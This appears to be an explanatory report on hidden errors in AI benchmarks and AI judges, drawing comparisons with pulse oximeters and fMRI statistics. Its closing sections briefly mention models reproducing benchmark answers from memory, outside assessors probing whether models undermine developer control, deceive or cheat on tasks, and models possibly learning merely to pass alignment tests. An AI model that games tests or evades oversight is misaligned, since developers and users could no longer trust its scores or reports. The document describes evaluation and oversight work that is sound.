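Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not mention, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. A high score could therefore reflect exposure to the answers as well as skill.

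OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those percentage points came from broken ones. Some tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

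### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, released in January 2025. That July, the research organization FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, a finding cited in *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked and revised the exam. More than a year and a half after the exam's release, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) described a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers were selecting questions for a study of models' step-by-step solutions and had left out multiple-choice questions, those with images and those that only required recall, so the 16% may not apply to the whole physics section.

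Wrong keys also occur in easier tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, and compared it with the original exam. In a high-school exam, two of the 25 multiple-choice questions had the wrong answer in the key. This check takes little work, but it finds an error only if nearly all the models' answers differ from the key. It misses the error if the models give the same wrong answer as the key, because the question then looks easy.

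A program that compares answers with a key can be wrong even when the key is correct. The grader in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) looked for listed wordings of the right answer and rejected correct answers phrased in other ways. An audit after the results were final changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right, enough to affect which model looked better. The grader gave the same verdicts every time it ran, so repeating the test would not have exposed the fault.

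### How the conditions compare with oximetry

AI judges don't need regulatory approval, but developers often justify using them by their overall rate of agreement with people. Like the ARMS, this rate pools all cases, so it can hide errors in a small group of them. Human ratings are also a less independent check than a blood test, because people and AI judges may both favor confident, polished answers.

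Researchers sometimes use one model to test another. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a stronger AI system to filter out pairs whose correct ranking seemed to have changed. Such filtering can also remove evidence of a bias that both models share. Suppose padding misleads a judge on 30 of 100 pairs and the checking model on 20, with 15 pairs in common. The checking model discards the 20 pairs that misled it, so the judge fails on 15 of the remaining 80. Its measured error rate is 19%, but its true error rate is 30%.

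OpenAI's first audit was also subject to verification bias. It covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find ones that let a wrong solution pass. Similarly, a doctor who orders blood tests only after low oximeter readings is unlikely to catch readings that are falsely high. Developers also have more reason to investigate an unexpectedly low score than a high one. The second audit also looked for tests that were too incomplete to catch wrong solutions. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the AI agents had found.

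Buyers of AI products can rarely do such checks themselves. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that companies use benchmark scores to choose tools, and argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without audit results and checks for leaked answers. The demand for oximeter results by skin tone is similar, since in both cases buyers see one overall figure and need to know how it was produced.

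### Why these errors may not last as long

Encouragingly, users of AI judges had a warning about bias from the start, unlike users of oximeters. According to Tapwal and colleagues, the researchers who introduced MT-Bench in 2023 reported in the same paper that AI judges favored longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from their own model family. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, compared with the 30 years between Jubran and Tobin's study and the Michigan letter.

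Tests of AI judges are also quick and cheap. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in five weeks. Soumik, an independent researcher, paid about a tenth of a cent to 1.5 cents per evaluation, even with the most elaborate prompts. Volunteers don't have to breathe low-oxygen air, as they do in tests of pulse oximeters, and researchers can show the same stored answers to every new judge. AI also helps to find errors in benchmarks. OpenAI writes that such audits were until recently too costly or impractical on a large scale.

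Some corrections to AI judges work. Soumik had judges reason step by step and rate five criteria, then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and counted differing verdicts as a tie. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from the additional ties. Changing the order also cannot by itself remove a preference for formatting, because each answer keeps its formatting in either position.

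Tapwal and colleagues reduced the influence of labels by making the judge write down its evidence, with passages from the source document, before scoring, and not letting it change these notes afterward. Zhou and colleagues instead trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature, which reduced several biases with little loss of general accuracy.

All of these methods are easiest to apply to a bias that someone has already thought of. Researchers have looked for position and length bias since 2023, but they have paid much less attention to formatting, the largest bias in Soumik's tests. Looking for unknown errors still takes a lot of work because it requires people or real outcomes. TASTE required several experts for every research question and produced 92 usable pairs.

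## How to look for an error that the standard check misses

An error is easiest to find in cases where someone already knows the right answer. In a known-truth test, researchers measure such cases with the instrument and count how often it is wrong.

### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain respond to a task. Each scan consists of tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and when software tests them all, some will look significant by chance. Researchers therefore set the software to limit the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false finding in a whole analysis, to 5%. Most use a cluster test, in which the software marks every voxel whose signal passes a first threshold, then tests whether any group of neighboring marked voxels is larger than chance would produce.

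In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson checked whether the 5% rate of false findings was real. They took scans of healthy people at rest from Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, and gave the software an invented timetable of tasks. Then they drew random groups from these scans and ran 3 million analyses, each done as a normal study would do it. Since there had been no task, any "active" region was a false finding.

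In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols reports that at least half of the analyses with a loose first threshold (p = 0.01) contained a false finding. With a stricter one (p = 0.001), the rate was much closer to 5% but almost always above it. The three most widely used programs relied on the assumption that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance. In real scans it fades more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than that assumption predicts.

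Demanding stronger evidence at the end of an analysis does not solve this. When Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) lowered the permitted error rate from 5% to 2.5% in *Cluster failure revisited*, false findings fell by only 12% instead of the expected 50%.

As with oximeters, there had been earlier warnings. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) reports that a previous test of single-subject analyses found false positives in up to 70% of cases. Discover's *Cluster Failure* attributes the sudden attention in 2016 partly to publication in a prominent journal and partly to an alarming sentence saying that the results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 studies.

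That number was roughly the whole fMRI literature. Nichols later estimated that 80% of the papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used the loose threshold:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal at first declined to print a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but then agreed. A second estimate, in 2018, was that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers were affected. Not all of them are wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis. By the first estimate, about 13,000 other papers had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

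The error persisted after it was exposed. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 142 of 270 cluster-based studies still used a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one. The loose threshold was the default in one of the three programs.

Critics objected that a resting brain is still active, so the scans were not truly empty. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) answered in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* with scans of people doing a task. They randomly split similar people into two groups, which should not differ, and found the same error rates. The developers of SPM, one of the programs, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a loose threshold, and that this was well known. Even if specialists knew this, thousands of papers had used that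 threshold.

The critics were partly right about Oulu. The 2018 study traced some of the false findings there to signals from large veins, which happened to match the invented timetable in many people. Those findings came from the scans as well as from the software's assumptions, so researchers also have to check that the answer they treat as known is true.

Resting scans can reveal only false findings. To learn what an instrument misses, someone has to plant a known signal. In September 2010, a few physicists secretly added a fake gravitational wave to the data of the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. Developers can test an AI judge the same way by planting mistakes in good answers, but the result applies to real mistakes only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

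### Changing one feature that should not matter

Testers who do not know the right answer can still alter an irrelevant feature and see whether the result changes, as researchers did with reward models and AI judges. The alteration must affect nothing else. Swapping the order of two answers keeps their wording the same, but padding an answer may also make it duller or clearer, and converting it into another dialect may make it sound unnatural.

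A careless design can reverse the result. In Soumik's test of length, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 pairs. Suppose a judge always chose the longer answer, but an analyst wrongly assumed that the longer answer always came second. The analyst would record 16 choices of the longer answer and 34 of the shorter one, and conclude that the judge preferred short answers. Soumik avoided this by checking which answer was longer in each pair. According to one passage of the paper, all five judges still preferred short answers, but the final figures show that three preferred long ones. The passage is probably left over from an earlier calculation.

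In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how far an LLM judge's scores move when another model rewrites the answers without changing their meaning. They then pull all scores toward the middle and add random noise, which guarantees that another such rewrite will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the adjusted scores correlated 61 to 99% with the original rankings.

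The guarantee covers only one fixed set of answers, and only changes whose effect is no larger than that of the changes tested. It also does not make the scores correct. If a judge gives every formatted answer an extra half point, the noise averages out over many answers but the bonus remains. Pulling scores toward the middle shrinks the bonus, but also shrinks real differences in quality by the same factor. If the original ranking was biased, a high correlation with it does not show that the scores are correct.

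### Checking a random sample, including the cases that pass

Changing only a feature that an instrument should ignore shows whether the instrument responds to it. Measuring how often the instrument is wrong in practice requires comparing it with the reference standard on a random sample of real cases. The sample must include cases that the instrument passed, because checking only the cases it flagged would miss any errors among the rest, a problem known as verification bias.

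Choosing readings at random matters more than collecting many of them. The veterans' hospitals had about 24,000 blood tests to compare with reassuring oximeter readings, but the sample wasn't random because doctors had chosen whom to test. Blood tests taken at the same time as 1,000 randomly chosen reassuring readings would have shown the overall share of hidden hypoxemia to within about 2 percentage points.

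Even when a sample contains no errors, the error rate for a small group within it could be high. If people check 300 answers that an AI judge approved and find nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But if only 30 of the 300 were in African American Language, the error rate for answers in that language could still be almost 10%. Testers can check more cases from a small group, as long as they record each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

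Checking normal readings in hospitals is difficult because it requires an arterial blood draw, which may not benefit the patient. The EXAKT team avoided extra punctures by using routine blood draws. Checking an AI judge harms nobody, but it takes time from people who know the subject.

### Equal groups and missed cases

A random sample contains few people from a small group, so a study that compares groups should recruit equal numbers from each. For a fixed total, this gives the smallest margin of error if the groups vary equally. With 85% light-skinned and 15% dark-skinned volunteers, a laboratory would need 196 people to measure the gap between the groups as precisely as it could with 100 people split equally. Bickler's 2005 experiment came close to an equal split.

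The number of patients a study needs also depends on what the researchers count. In the earlier threshold example, an upward bias of 1.5 points raised the share of missed cases from 7% to 23% at a true saturation of 91%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study needs about 75 patients with low oxygen in each group. If only 16% of patients have low oxygen, as in EXAKT's blood samples, it must recruit about 470 patients per group. Laboratories can use fewer people because they lower the volunteers' oxygen on purpose.

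The equivalent test for an AI judge is to collect the same number of wrong answers from each group and count how many the judge approves at the pass mark developers use.

Results from equal-sized groups need to be weighted by each group's actual share of cases before anyone uses them as an overall figure. Suppose an oximeter misses 23% of low-oxygen cases in one group and 7% in the other. The average over equal groups is 15%, but if the first group makes up only 15% of patients with low oxygen, the overall rate is 9.4%.

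### A second method that can fail differently

When the reference standard is missing or in doubt, researchers can measure the same thing in another way. X-ray measurements exposed the error in Millikan's oil-drop experiment because they did not depend on the viscosity of air.

The fMRI researchers used a permutation test, which compares two groups of people by shuffling the group labels many times and recording the largest cluster after each shuffle. The real cluster counts as significant only if it is larger than 95% of these chance clusters. Because the shuffled data show how large chance clusters are, the test does not need the programs' assumption about how similarity fades with distance. In comparisons of two groups, its false positive rate was the expected 5%, and the contrast with the standard method helped the researchers locate the fault.

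Signals from veins in the Oulu scans caused too many false findings in both the standard method and the one-group version of the permutation test. With only one group, there are no labels to shuffle, so the analyst instead reverses the sign of randomly chosen people's results. Eklund and colleagues then cleaned the scans with software that removes artifacts like these vein signals. Its standard setting did not solve the problem, but after they retrained the software on hand-labeled data from ten people at each site, the permutation test's error rate fell to 5%. The standard method they tested on the cleaned scans still had too many false positives.

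It is hard to know how independent two AI judges are, since developers train their models on much of the same text. One version of Zhao and colleagues' method for separating quality from shared preferences requires three groups of judges whose remaining errors are unrelated, which nobody can confirm from the scores alone. Adding a different kind of check, such as running a program, looking up a citation or having a computer verify a proof, is usually better than adding another judge. These checks have their own faults, as the broken tests in SWE-bench showed, but adding headings and bullet points to an answer does not change their results.

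### Hiding the result until the analysis is finished

Even independent methods can agree on a wrong number if experimenters stop looking for faults once their results are close to the accepted value, as Birge thought physicists had done with the speed of light. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result from the people who correct the data.

Frank Dunnington hid the answer from himself in the early 1930s when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked the machinist to make the angle about 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value, and he measured it only after finishing the rest of the analysis. Physicists now usually hide a number in the software or the electronics. For the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, two people outside the team set a clock to a secret frequency. The team could check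 its data for consistency but could not calculate the final result until it opened the envelopes containing the frequency in February 2021.

In the earlier speed-of-light example, a physicist stopped at 299,777 km/s because the accepted value was 299,776. If a colleague had secretly added 212 to every result, the display would have shown 299,989. With no reason to stop there, the physicist would have had to use other tests to decide whether the apparatus was sound.

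Developers who compare AI models could replace the models' names with codes until they have settled the judge's instructions and the rules for discarding faulty questions. Otherwise they may examine the questions their own model failed more closely than the ones it passed. If they find a mistake after revealing the names, they should correct it and publish the results from before and after the correction.

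Blinding does nothing about a fault that nobody looks for. Millikan would still have used the wrong viscosity.

### Correcting a score once the error is known

Suppose an AI judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. The share it accepts overall is a mixture of both kinds:

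observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Two hypothetical models both score 70% with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.95. The judge's specificity is 0.80 for the first model and 0.60 for the second, perhaps because the second model's wrong answers are better written.

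First model: (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 67%

Second model: (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55 = 55%

A leaderboard would show a tie between models that are 12 points apart. A developer who corrected both scores with the average specificity of 0.70 would get 62% for each and still see a tie, so developers have to test the judge separately on each model's answers.

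The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Estimating specificity from 100 human-checked wrong answers per model would by itself add a margin of error of about 3.5 points to the first result and 8 points to the second. As the judge gets closer to guessing, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected score becomes useless.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels differently. The judge grades a large set of answers, while people and the judge both grade a smaller random set. The average difference between them on the smaller set serves as the correction:

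estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average − human average on the small set)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers, it accepts 72% and people accept 60%, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. If the judge wrongly accepted 14% of the 400 and wrongly rejected 2%, the margin of error is about 3.8 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.8 points, and matching the combined estimate's margin would take about 620 human labels.

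If the judge were worse and disagreed with the people on 30% of the answers, with the same average difference, the combined estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.

Such methods are also limited for the newest models, which may be as capable as any available judge. Feuer and colleagues cite a result that when the judge is only as accurate as the model it grades, these methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

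Rogan and Gladen's formula still works if the new answers are better or worse overall than the checked ones, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference requires the checked answers to be a random sample of the kind being graded, but it can use any numerical score. Neither method corrects individual verdicts. An average correction for all users may be wrong for speakers of one dialect, so that group needs its own checked sample.

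In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend correcting the judge's score with human-labeled examples and reporting a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both those examples and the test answers. They also suggest labeling a few examples first to decide whether the remaining labeling should focus on estimating sensitivity or specificity. Readers also need the raw score to see how large the correction is.

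### Who gets to check

An outside laboratory can buy an oximeter and test it, but companies often keep their most advanced AI models, and the tests they use on them before release, in-house. In 2026, two companies let outsiders examine some of them.

On October 15, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

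METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed what was missing where it could. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, though they cannot repeat the analysis.

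The access has already produced a second opinion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside assessors. The table combines the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* with announcements from two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

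| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice (six people, four months) |
| METR | misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks (six weeks) |
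| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's and Transluce's assignments come closest to looking for errors that the standard check misses. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see selected internal tests and can request more, but OpenAI decides which requests to grant. If a company mostly shows the tests it already trusts, the assessor has the same problem as a researcher who has blood results only from patients whom doctors chose to test. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined, so the selection will at least be visible, but it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

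Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots." Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. They can publish what they hear only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with other employees.

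Full access would still leave a harder problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. METR and Transluce therefore have to work out what to compare the tests with.

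### Groups nobody thought of

Researchers can recruit equal groups only if they know which groups to compare. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as dialect, age over 65 or a question about medicine, define 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination with 75 cases would take 76,800 cases, and the characteristic that matters might not be among the ten.

A more practical approach is to collect errors first and then look for what they have in common. Eklund and colleagues found the problem with veins by mapping where the false findings occurred. The pattern pointed to a large vein at the top of the brain, although a standard tool for checking scan quality had shown no major difference between Oulu and the other sites. A team that audits an AI judge could likewise look for a pattern in the wrong verdicts from a random sample. It would then have to confirm any suspected pattern on new cases.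 However, a random sample of a few hundred cases will probably miss an error that affects one user in a thousand.

### When the human reference is wrong

Most of these methods treat the reference standard as the truth. For AI judges, that standard is usually human opinion, and people also make systematic errors.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct and an AI judge classifies all of them correctly. The human checkers accept all 600 correct answers, but also 40 of the 400 wrong ones, because these are confident and well written. Measured against the checkers, the judge seems to have rejected 40 of 640 correct answers, which gives it a sensitivity of 94%. Rogan and Gladen's formula then changes the judge's estimate of the share of correct answers from the true 60% to 64%. Prediction-powered inference would also give 64% on average.

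Checkers can reduce such errors by taking more time, working separately before they compare notes, and using tools to verify facts. For some tasks, a later outcome, such as whether a program ran or an experiment worked, can replace their opinion. Advice on a personal problem, or a proposal that nobody carries out, may never have an outcome to check against.
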